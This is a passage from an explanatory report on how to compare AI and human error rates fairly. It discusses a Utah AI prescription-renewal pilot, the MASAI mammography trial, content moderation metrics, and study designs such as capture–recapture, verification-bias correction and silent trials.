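The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already operating safely at the normal standard of care. They also said that the AI had to make the checks the board had listed, and that they could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe.

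The board is describing how renewals should work, but they may not work that way in practice. If clinicians often approve them from a queue, some patients are already staying on the wrong drugs, and the board's criticism also applies to ordinary care. The state's reply, however, applies only to the first phase. In the second, physicians will review renewals after the AI has issued them, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases. If the AI made five dangerous renewals, a random 10% sample would have a 59% chance of missing all of them.

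The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* also reports that the pilot had led to no serious safety incidents after about three months. Because a physician had to approve every renewal, this is little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. When physicians disagreed with the AI, the company rated the risk to the patient as minor-to-moderate at most.

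The board had a stronger case on particular drugs. In May the state proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, after members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about such drugs. It also proposed extra questions about bleeding before the AI renews a blood thinner. The office conceded that comparing the AI with emergency doctors or pharmacists was "not a complete defense", because they can see the patient or may know their history. Missing information also matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

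The comparison also has to include patients who never get a renewal. The state's memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Many of them have reasons that a faster renewal wouldn't fix, such as cost or side effects. But if someone stops taking a blood pressure drug because the next appointment is two months away and then has a stroke, no one will record it as a prescribing error. Counting only bad renewals would make the slower system look safer than it is, just as most incident records do for the "do nothing" adviser in NOHARM.

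The state doesn't yet have robust evidence that the pilot helps patients take their medicines. The patients who chose to use it may also be healthier or more organised than other patients, so comparing their health with everyone else's could make the AI look better than it is.

### Finding the cancers that both sides missed

Breast screening allows a better count of misses, because a dangerous cancer that a radiologist overlooks will usually cause symptoms later, whether or not the radiologist used AI. Researchers in Sweden counted misses this way in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The AI also marked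 suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the *Lancet* in 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
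| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat AI-supported reading as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, which they narrowly did. So the trial shows that AI-supported reading didn't lead to many more missed cancers, but doesn't prove that it led to fewer. Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI, with almost no increase in false alarms.

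The increase from 73.8% to 80.5% in the share of cancers that screening caught may overstate the benefit to women. The trial assigned women at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Screening with AI found 76 more, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 were probably cancers that standard reading would have found at the next screening, and some of the difference could be chance. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman. Finding those raises the share of cancers that screening catches, but the woman may have surgery she doesn't need.

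Counting interval cancers avoids this problem because they are all diagnosed outside screening. Some grow quickly and weren't visible on the earlier mammogram, so they aren't mistakes, but random assignment should give both groups about the same number of those. Without the follow-up, the researchers would have known about the 338 and 262 cancers that screening found, but not about the other 175. At least one radiologist read each mammogram in both groups, though, so even MASAI can't show how many cancers the AI would miss on its own.

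## Comparisons of automated and human content moderation

Unlike a missed cancer, a rule-breaking post that a moderator misses may never come to light.

Large platforms usually moderate in four steps. Software scores new posts and removes those that seem almost certain to break the rules. Users report some of the posts it leaves up. Reviewers, who may now be people or language models, decide what to do with reported posts and those with borderline scores. Anyone whose post comes down can then appeal.

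Platforms have a record of every removal, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires them to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict a user's content. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million of these statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. But people seldom recheck the posts left up, which include most of a platform's correct decisions and all of its missed violations. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between EU users and platforms, includes posts left up among the disputes it will settle, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), but someone has to see the post and object first.

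Checking mainly the posts that were removed causes verification bias, an error that arises when the decision being tested determines which cases are checked. Platforms can correct it by also checking a random sample of unflagged posts.

### What the usual measures count

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts that break a platform's rules. Software removes 49,000 of them, and user reports lead to the removal of another 1,000. The proactive rate is the share of removals that the platform made before anyone reported the post. Here it is 49,000 out of 50,000, or 98%, although 95% of the violations are still online.

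Suppose the platform also removes 5,000 harmless posts, 4,900 of them through software and 100 after user reports. Users appeal 1,000 of these removals and win 800.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate | 53,900 of 55,000 removals | 98% |
| Precision (share of removals that were correct) | 50,000 of 55,000 removals | 91% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 800 of 1,000 appeals | 80% |
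| Removals overturned on appeal | 800 of 55,000 removals | 1.5% |
| Recall (share of violations removed) | 50,000 of 1,000,000 violations | 5% |

The proactive rate is the share of removed violations that a platform found before users reported them. It makes automation look good partly because its denominator leaves out violations that both the software and the users missed. If users stopped reporting posts, the rate would rise to 100% while more violations stayed up. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Readers cannot tell from these figures how many scam ads the company missed.

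Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, cite leaked documents indicating that Facebook removed only about 5% of hateful content in 2021. They also audited Twitter by having three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, then checking five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up. The other 20% overstates how much Twitter removed, because some users delete their own tweets. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account.

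Reversals on appeal give only a minimum count of wrongful removals, because many people never appeal. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) gives the example of a platform that removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those decisions. If all the reversals corrected errors, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate below 3% would have broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for some other reason, such as goodwill.

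The same reasoning gives a maximum for recall. If the platform left up 140,000 posts that it later removed because of user reports, its recall is at most 1,000,000 out of 1,140,000, or 88%. These checks can show that moderation is worse than a company claims, but not that it is good. A company can also reduce the number of reversals by granting fewer appeals.

Prevalence, the share of all content views that show rule-breaking content, is a better guide to what users see. Platforms estimate it by labelling a random sample, so it doesn't depend on user reports. YouTube's violative view rate is a similar measure for videos. But prevalence describes the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much the software and the reviewers each contributed. It can also fall because users post less rule-breaking content.

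The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.06% to 0.07% at the end of 2024, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times as high. Meta has variously attributed increases to more people sharing such content, its attempts to remove fewer posts by mistake, new training for the people who label the samples, and real-world events. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it can't measure the prevalence of misinformation in the same way, so there is no such figure for misinformation.

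### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard template, and the first reports to use it cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compiled the results, including these five.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
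|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave a post up. Because most posts are harmless, software can have high accuracy while missing most violations. If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of them broke the rules. Software that removed nothing would then also be 98.9% accurate.

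YouTube's software reportedly catches one violation in 670, while TikTok's catches 94%. The gap is so large that the companies are probably counting different things, which the rules allow. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA doesn't define accuracy, so a platform could report the share of its removals that no appeal overturned. The template also asks for recall "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense because recall depends on the violations that nobody removed.

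The template includes error figures only for automated moderation, which is the bigger problem for a comparison with people. Its section on human moderators covers staffing. A reader can learn that about 2.4% of TikTok's automated removals were wrong, but not whether its human moderators do better.

Outsiders can't always tell which decisions were automated. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the public database as fully automated.

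### Meta's claims about AI and human reviewers

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would make fewer moderation mistakes. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. By August, it had reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%.

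That doesn't mean Meta's decisions became four times as accurate, because a platform that enforces its rules less will inevitably make fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today pointed out. Removals in some categories fell by as much as half in early 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The digital rights group SMEX added that Meta had also changed how it assesses violations such as hate speech, which makes the figures from before and after the change hard to compare.

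Precision is more informative because it accounts for the number of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports worldwide precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore wrong, at the better end of the estimate for December 2024. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

Unlike these figures, several of Meta's later claims compare AI with people. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside companies that supply reviewers. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times article, reports a broader claim from the company's tests.

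| Area | What Meta reports for AI | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity impersonation | Better detection in one test, without figures | Existing software and human reviewers together |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as many violations caught, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | Meta's review teams |
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | Review teams, without a count of what they caught |
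| Content policies in general | 13% fewer errors and 10% more violations caught | Human reviewers |

These results may well be right, but Meta's announcement doesn't give the size of the samples, how it chose them or who decided which answers were correct. The scam figure also includes only what AI caught and people missed, not what people caught and AI would have missed.

The meaning of Meta's figures for sexual solicitation depends largely on how it defines a mistake rate. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, of which 100 are harmless. If the mistake rate is the share of removals that are wrong, theirs is 10%. An AI that finds twice as many violations with a mistake rate of 4% would remove 1,875 posts, of which 75 are harmless. Its mistake rate is 60% lower, but it wrongly removes only 25% fewer posts.

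Figures from a working platform can also favour AI because the AI gets the easier cases. Suppose software decides 9,000 clear-cut posts and gets 90 wrong, then passes the 1,000 hardest to people, who get 150 wrong. The software's error rate is 1% and the reviewers' is 15%. But if the software would have got 250 of the hard posts wrong, the reviewers prevented 100 mistakes. A fair test has to give both the same posts. Meta may have done this in its tests, but it doesn't say so in its announcement.

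The human baseline may soon be out of date as well. According to The Decoder, language models took over about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, and the company wants to exceed 90% for some types of content. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, write that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring the quality of automated decisions. If people stop deciding ordinary cases, their error rate on those cases will be known only from old records or special tests.

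### Testing models and moderators on the same posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. Two of the researchers judged each post independently under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled disagreements. The study compared the models with Bluesky's own moderation service, which uses software to find material such as pornography and people to identify rudeness, intolerance and threats. It therefore doesn't compare AI with people alone.

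The most useful part is a random sample of 1,000 posts, because it includes posts that nobody had flagged. The researchers judged 27 of them unsafe. Google's Gemini 3.5 found 18 of the 27 but also flagged about 15 safe posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found about 16 and flagged some 35 safe ones. Bluesky's service flagged no safe posts but found only 12% of the unsafe ones, or about three. (The researchers also report that it flagged 0.6% of the sample, which would be six posts, so it may have found 22%.)

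Gemini's advantage in recall is large, but its recall was estimated from very few unsafe posts, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 83%. It would also wrongly flag about 17 million posts if its false-alarm rate held across the 1.14 billion posts that the researchers collected over ten months. Whether Gemini is better than Bluesky's service depends on how much worse it is to miss a threat than to put a warning on a harmless joke.

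The researchers also chose 1,000 unflagged posts that resembled ones Bluesky had flagged, and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. The four models in their main comparison found between 84% and 88% of the unsafe posts. Bluesky was bound to find none, because the researchers had picked only posts it hadn't flagged. A third sample contained only posts that Bluesky had flagged, so its recall there was bound to be 100%. Neither sample can show whether the models or Bluesky miss more violations.

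Human reviewers did better than models in an earlier study. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram to test whether models could identify content that advertisers might want to avoid. Professional reviewers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1, and the best models scored 0.91. One of those models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, found slightly more of the risky videos than the reviewers did (98% against 97%), but only 84% of the videos it flagged were risky, compared with 98% for the reviewers.

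The models are now badly out of date, and the method favoured the reviewers. The study treated the reviewers' decisions as correct unless a senior colleague, who checked a sample, overruled them. It counted a model as wrong whenever it disagreed with the resulting label. In one case, all the models correctly put a video about a fictional serial killer in the category for death and injury, which the reviewer had missed. The models got credit only because the senior colleague corrected the label.

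### When the correct answer is somebody's opinion

Whether a post is rude is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a crash happened or whether a patient has malaria, which a laboratory can confirm. Researchers can therefore only measure moderators against other people's opinions.

*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares language models with Bluesky's moderators and two of the study's researchers. On rudeness, the human raters agreed with each other on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%. By this standard, the models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than people.

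Meta claims 13% fewer errors. If reviewers made errors on 10% of posts, that would mean 13 fewer errors in every 1,000 posts. The people in the Bluesky study disagreed with each other on 80 to 170 posts in every 1,000. A large enough sample could still reveal a difference of 13, but a different panel of judges might reverse the result.

A comparison can also favor human reviewers if they make the same mistakes as the judges who label the posts. Suppose a platform's training has taught everyone to misread a slang word, so the official labels are wrong for 50 of 1,000 posts. A reviewer with the same training makes the same 50 mistakes and gets a perfect score. An AI that makes only 20 mistakes, all on other posts, disagrees with the labels on 70 posts and scores 93%, lower than the reviewer despite making fewer than half as many mistakes.

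This bias can favour AI too. According to The Decoder, Meta trains its models on past decisions by human reviewers. If those models have learned the slang mistake, it will also be counted as correct when they make it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all make the same mistakes, measured precision is too high and there are too few successful appeals to reveal the problem.

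Meta's moderation figures depend heavily on how people label posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people per post and a third to break ties. People also label the samples used to estimate prevalence. On Instagram, the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose by about half at the end of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better training and review procedures for the labelers, which changed how they judged posts.

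AI may soon supply some of the labels as well. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. In the following report, it credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The improvement could be real, but if the AI that removes posts and the AI that labels the sample overlook the same images, the prevalence figure won't include them.

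Researchers can report disagreement among moderators even though they can't eliminate it. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of moderation on Reddit, scores six models separately on disputed and undisputed cases. An error on a post that every moderator would remove is much stronger evidence against a model than an error on a post they disagree about.

### The case for automation and the case for human context

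One argument for automating moderation is that people can't read all of the hundreds of billions of posts and comments that Facebook and Instagram users produce every quarter. Meta says its newer AI works in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. AI is also cheaper. In the study by Levi and colleagues, human review of the videos cost $974, while one of the two best models cost $28.

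Automation can also spare human reviewers from watching violence and abuse all day, which can damage their mental health. This is a benefit even if the AI is no more accurate than the reviewers, but error rates don't measure it.

Consistency is a more mixed advantage. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95% to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when they gave it more or less detailed versions of the rules. But two models with the same rules often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. A consistent system can also repeat a mistake across an entire platform, which a tired reviewer can't do. Meta reported that a bug more than doubled its wrongful removals for a short time in late 2025.

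The case for human review is that the meaning of a post often depends on its context. Levi and colleagues describe models that flagged a video about a "grass dealer" as drug content, although it was about a lawn care company. Tonneau and colleagues found that software confused hateful tweets with ones that were merely offensive or that quoted hate speech to discuss it. GPT-5.1, the most advanced model they tested, found most of the hateful tweets but also flagged many harmless ones. Employees at Meta have raised similar concerns. One told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

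Because violations are rare, even a low rate of false positives can produce more wrong flags than correct ones. In the Twitter audit, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, software that caught 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 261 tweets correctly and 997 wrongly out of every 100,000. About four in five of its flags would be mistakes.

Tonneau and colleagues therefore want software to choose which tweets people review. Reviewers could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading only the 3.2% that the software scored highest. In the simulation, with the number of moderators Twitter reported, this approach would have prevented only about a quarter of users' exposure to hate speech. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. The simulation assumes that reviewers decide correctly, even though the study's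 annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as hate. The approach would also do little to protect reviewers, because the software would send them the tweets most likely to be hateful.

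## Study designs that correct the bias

No single study design repairs every fault in these comparisons. A randomised trial gives the AI and the doctors similar patients, but if the hospital logs every AI error and only half of the doctors' errors, the comparison will still be wrong. Rechecking every case corrects the error counts but doesn't help if the AI got the easier patients. Researchers therefore need to identify the fault before choosing a design, and they often need to combine two designs.

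### One blinded check for both sides

When human and AI errors are not equally likely to be recorded, researchers can look for errors themselves instead of relying on the records. They draw random samples of human and AI cases, remove anything that reveals whether a human or an AI made the decision, and have the same judges grade every case by the same rules.

In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten primary care clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For each visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from either one of two AI models or the clinician who had treated the patient. They marked the items they disagreed with and noted anything missing, so the count included omissions, which incident reports rarely include. Each reviewer received $1,000, or $12.50 per visit.

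Blinded judges will miss some errors, but they should miss about the same share of the AI's errors as of the humans', in which case the bias factor is about one and the ratio is roughly right. False alarms don't cancel out, and they make a real difference look smaller, whichever side it favours. Suppose an AI makes errors in 5% of cases and doctors in 10%, and the judges catch every error but also object to 10% of the correct decisions. They will report errors in 14.5% of the AI's cases and 19% of the doctors'. The AI makes half as many errors but appears to make only 24% fewer.

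Blinding can also fail, because AI often writes in a recognisable style. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* describes a study in which physicians first rated AI answers knowing which model had written them, and later rated answers without knowing the source. But the physicians asked different questions in the two stages, which could explain a change in their ratings. A cleaner test would show the same answers to two groups and reveal the source to only one.

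Judges who grade only the final answer can miss dangerous steps before it. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) reports that clinical AI systems made unsafe decisions even when their final diagnosis was acceptable. Grading each step is harder, though. In that study, the best agreement between AI judges was 0.66 on final diagnoses but only 0.45 on individual decisions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

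### Estimating what neither list contains

Researchers can estimate how many crashes went unreported if two separate lists cover the same events. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists developed it to count wild animals by marking some, releasing them and checking how many in the next catch had marks.

Suppose the police have records of 300 injury crashes in a city and the hospitals have records of 200, with 100 crashes in both. The police know about 100 of the hospitals' 200 crashes, or half. If they also know about half of all the others, their 300 crashes are half of the total, which must be 600:

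> estimated total = (crashes in list A × crashes in list B) / crashes in both

The two lists together contain 400 different crashes, and about 200 more are in neither. The police record 50% of crashes, so an analyst comparing these drivers with an AI would double the police count.

*Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the usual assumptions of capture-recapture. The two lists must be independent, so that being in one doesn't make a crash more or less likely to be in the other. Every crash must have the same chance of entering a given list, and the set of crashes must not change between the two counts.

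Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Serious crashes bring both the police and an ambulance, so they tend to be in both lists, while minor ones tend to be in neither. The overlap then makes the police look better informed than they are, and the estimated total is too low. Sun and colleagues measure the dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a crash in list A is also in list B, divided by the odds for a crash that isn't in list A. With two lists,

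> crashes in neither list = odds ratio × (only in A × only in B) / in both

An odds ratio of one means the lists are independent. The next table applies other values to the same 300, 200 and 100 crashes.

| Odds ratio | Crashes in neither list | Total | Share the police recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 500 | 60% |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | 50% |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 38% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,200 | 25% |

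Analysts can't estimate the odds ratio from the data, because it depends on the crashes that nobody recorded. Sun and colleagues therefore suggest that analysts state a range they can defend for the ratio and report the resulting range of crash totals. If the lists overlap because both are more likely to include serious crashes, the estimate of human crashes is too low, so a finding that the AI is safer remains conservative. If some injured drivers go to hospital to avoid the police, the estimate is too high, which makes the AI look safer by comparison.

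Sango, Testa and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, used the method in Bamako, Mali. Over four months the police recorded 1,432 people injured or killed and health facilities recorded 3,587, with 603 in both. The estimated total was 8,512, so the police had recorded only 17% of the victims, though they had recorded 58% of the estimated 99 deaths. A comparison based on police data would therefore be much less biased for deaths than for injuries.

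The result depends on matching the two lists correctly. A computer found 400 of the 603 matches, and the researchers found the other 203 by hand, mainly from people's names. Without the manual matches, the same formula would have given an estimate of about 12,800 victims, which is 50% higher. When Sango and colleagues made separate estimates for subgroups and added them up, the totals ranged from about 8,000 to 10,300, depending on the subgroups chosen.

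The arithmetic is simple, so outsiders can check it if researchers publish their counts. According to *Retraction* (2026), a notice in *PLOS One*, a capture–recapture study of road deaths and injuries in Ethiopia reported totals that didn't follow from its own police and hospital counts.

The method also can't count events that had no chance of entering one of the lists. A crash that dents two cars and hurts nobody won't appear in hospital records, so researchers can't use police and hospital lists to estimate how many such crashes go unreported.

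Researchers can avoid the problem of dependence by making the second list a random sample. Epidemiologists call this an anchor stream. The first list can then be as unrepresentative as it likes, according to *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). Suppose a clinic has 10,000 visits a year and its incident reports contain 60 errors. Independent reviewers check a random 5% of the visits and find 15 errors, of which 12 are new. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives the formula:

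> estimated total = errors in the existing list + (new errors in the sample / share sampled)

The total here is 60 + 12/0.05 = 300 errors, so the incident reports contain one error in five. If the clinic did the same calculation for visits handled by an AI, it would have both recording probabilities in the observed-ratio formula.

An anchor stream must meet its own conditions, which *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists for disease testing. Selection for the sample must not affect who enters the other list. For example, a clinician must not become more likely to file a report on a visit because they know reviewers will check it. The reviewers must record negative results as well as positive ones, link the two lists, and reach nearly everyone they sampled. Their check must also be accurate, which is the hardest condition to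 meet when an error is a matter of opinion.

### Auditing the cases nobody flagged

If a hospital checks mostly the patients an AI flagged, verification bias makes the AI look better at finding illness than it is.

Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and tests show that 80 of them are ill. The hospital also tests 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and finds two who are ill. Among the patients tested, the AI caught 80 of the 82 who were ill, so its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it finds, called recall in content moderation) appears to be 98%. But the hospital tested only a tenth of the unflagged patients. If the rest are ill at the same rate, about 20 of the 900 are ill, so the AI caught 80 of about 100 ill patients, and its corrected sensitivity is about 80%.

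This is the Begg–Greenes correction. It also corrects the opposite error in specificity, the share of healthy patients the AI doesn't flag. Here the correction raises specificity from 81% to 98%.

The correction assumes that the tested patients are typical of everyone with the same AI result. A random audit makes this true. If doctors instead choose whom to test based on symptoms, the 90 tested patients will be sicker than the other 810, and the AI will seem to have missed more patients than it did.

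Even a random audit can be too small. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, found that the correction becomes unreliable when the audit turns up only a few missed cases. In the example, finding one ill patient among the 90 instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 80% to 89%, and finding three would lower it to 73%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 97%.

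Cronin and Vickers describe a cervical cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. By contrast, a heart disease study with 32 missed cases reported 65%, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed that by only three percentage points. In their simulations, a 5,000-patient study that checked 10% of patients, mostly those with high test results, gave an estimate about as precise as a 100-patient study that checked everyone. This imprecision is worst for safe systems, because their audits find the fewest misses.

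Checking flagged and unflagged patients in different ways causes another bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of any later sign of a clot. If the weaker check misses some clots, the scan looks more accurate than it is.

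If an AI and a doctor read the same scans, a study can compare their cancer detection rates without a complete audit, but it can't compare them in other respects. Suppose everyone flagged by either has a biopsy, and the AI finds 80 cancers and the doctor 70, including 60 that both find. The AI's detection rate is 14% higher than the doctor's, however many cancers both missed, because the unknown total is the same for both and cancels out.

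The ratio of the AI's misses to the doctor's depends on the total number of cancers, which is unknown. Of the 90 known cancers, the AI missed 10 and the doctor 20, so the AI seems to miss half as many. If another 30 cancers escaped both, the counts are 40 and 50, and the AI misses only 20% fewer. A claim about missed cancers therefore needs an audit of scans that both the AI and the doctor cleared. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how to extend the Begg–Greenes correction to several tests on the same people.

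### Outcomes that depend on a human decision

An audit works only if the correct answer can still be determined. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned to court. The data therefore contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released, and can't show whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge jailed.

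Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied it in bail decisions. It also arises in lending, where a bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and in medicine, where a hospital may learn of a patient's blood clot only if a doctor ordered the scan.

Differences between decision-makers partly solve the problem, because a lenient judge releases people whom a strict judge would have jailed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called contraction, which uses these differences. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return. A strict judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, of whom 12 fail to return. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the researcher removes the 20 riskiest.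 If ten of those 20 failed to return, the remaining 70 include eight failures, compared with 12 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

The method assumes that the two judges receive similar defendants, which is reasonable if the court assigns cases more or less at random. It also has to assume that the algorithm would have jailed the ten people whom the lenient judge jailed, because nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. And it can't evaluate an algorithm that releases more than 90% of defendants.

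Another approach fills in the missing outcomes: if several decision-makers consistently rejected similar cases, it assumes those cases would have gone badly. This is risky when comparing people with AI, because it assumes people are right whenever they agree.

Adjusting for the facts in the file may not be enough either. A judge may have noticed that a defendant's family was in court, which isn't in the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such facts leads to misleading evaluations, and calculates a range for the algorithm's performance instead of a single figure. In the bail example, between zero and ten of the ten jailed defendants could have failed if released, so releasing everyone would have led to between 18 and 28 failures.

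A range can be enough to settle a comparison. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show how to test whether an existing algorithm could still be the best available under one way of measuring accuracy and fairness. If it could not, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for each of two groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

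### Random assignment and silent trials

If the AI and the people worked under different conditions, the strongest remedy is to assign the work at random. Researchers can randomise individual cases, clinicians or whole sites, and each choice has a drawback.

Randomising cases gives the most precise result for a given number of patients. But if the same doctor sees some patients with an AI and others without it, the doctor may apply what they learned from the AI to the unassisted patients. This spillover makes the two groups more alike, so the trial underestimates the AI's effect, good or bad. Randomising clinicians, as in the Penda trial, reduces the spillover, and randomising sites reduces it further.

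The price is a smaller effective sample, because patients of the same clinician or clinic tend to have similar results:

> effective sample = patients / (1 + (patients per group − 1) × correlation within groups)

Suppose a trial has 9,000 patients and the correlation between outcomes in the same randomised group is 0.01. If it randomises 100 clinicians who each see 90 patients, it is about as informative as a trial that randomised 4,800 patients individually. If it randomises ten clinics of 900 patients each, that number falls to about 900.

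Randomised driving trials are possible too. A ride-hailing company with both robotaxis and human drivers could assign suitable trips to either at random. This would match the two groups on streets, hours and weather without the adjustments that researchers now make. The company would still have to record crashes the same way for both and count the empty miles between trips.

Since trials are expensive, *AI as an intervention* recommends starting with silent trials, in which an AI runs on real cases as they arrive but nobody who makes decisions can see its output. The AI and the clinicians therefore face the same patients at the same time, and a poor answer from the AI can't hurt anyone. The developers must also leave the AI unchanged during the test.

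In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested an AI that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On older images, the AI had scored an AUROC of 0.90, meaning it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery above one that didn't. On new patients, its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

The main cause was the format of the image files. When the researchers converted the new images to the old format, the score rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 on another set of new patients. The failed version had flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, and it would have looked perfect to someone who counted only missed cases.

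A silent trial can't show that an AI is better than clinicians if the clinicians' decisions define the right answer. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery, so any disagreement with the surgeons counted as the AI's mistake. A fair comparison needs an independent check of the AI's and the clinicians' answers, such as a blinded panel or a later test.

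Silent trials also can't measure how people would respond to the AI. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) recommends comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together, so that the AI doesn't get credit for what the people contributed. A silent trial covers the first two, but the third requires letting people see the output. The paper also recommends testing people without the AI after they have used it for a while, because relying on it may erode their skills.

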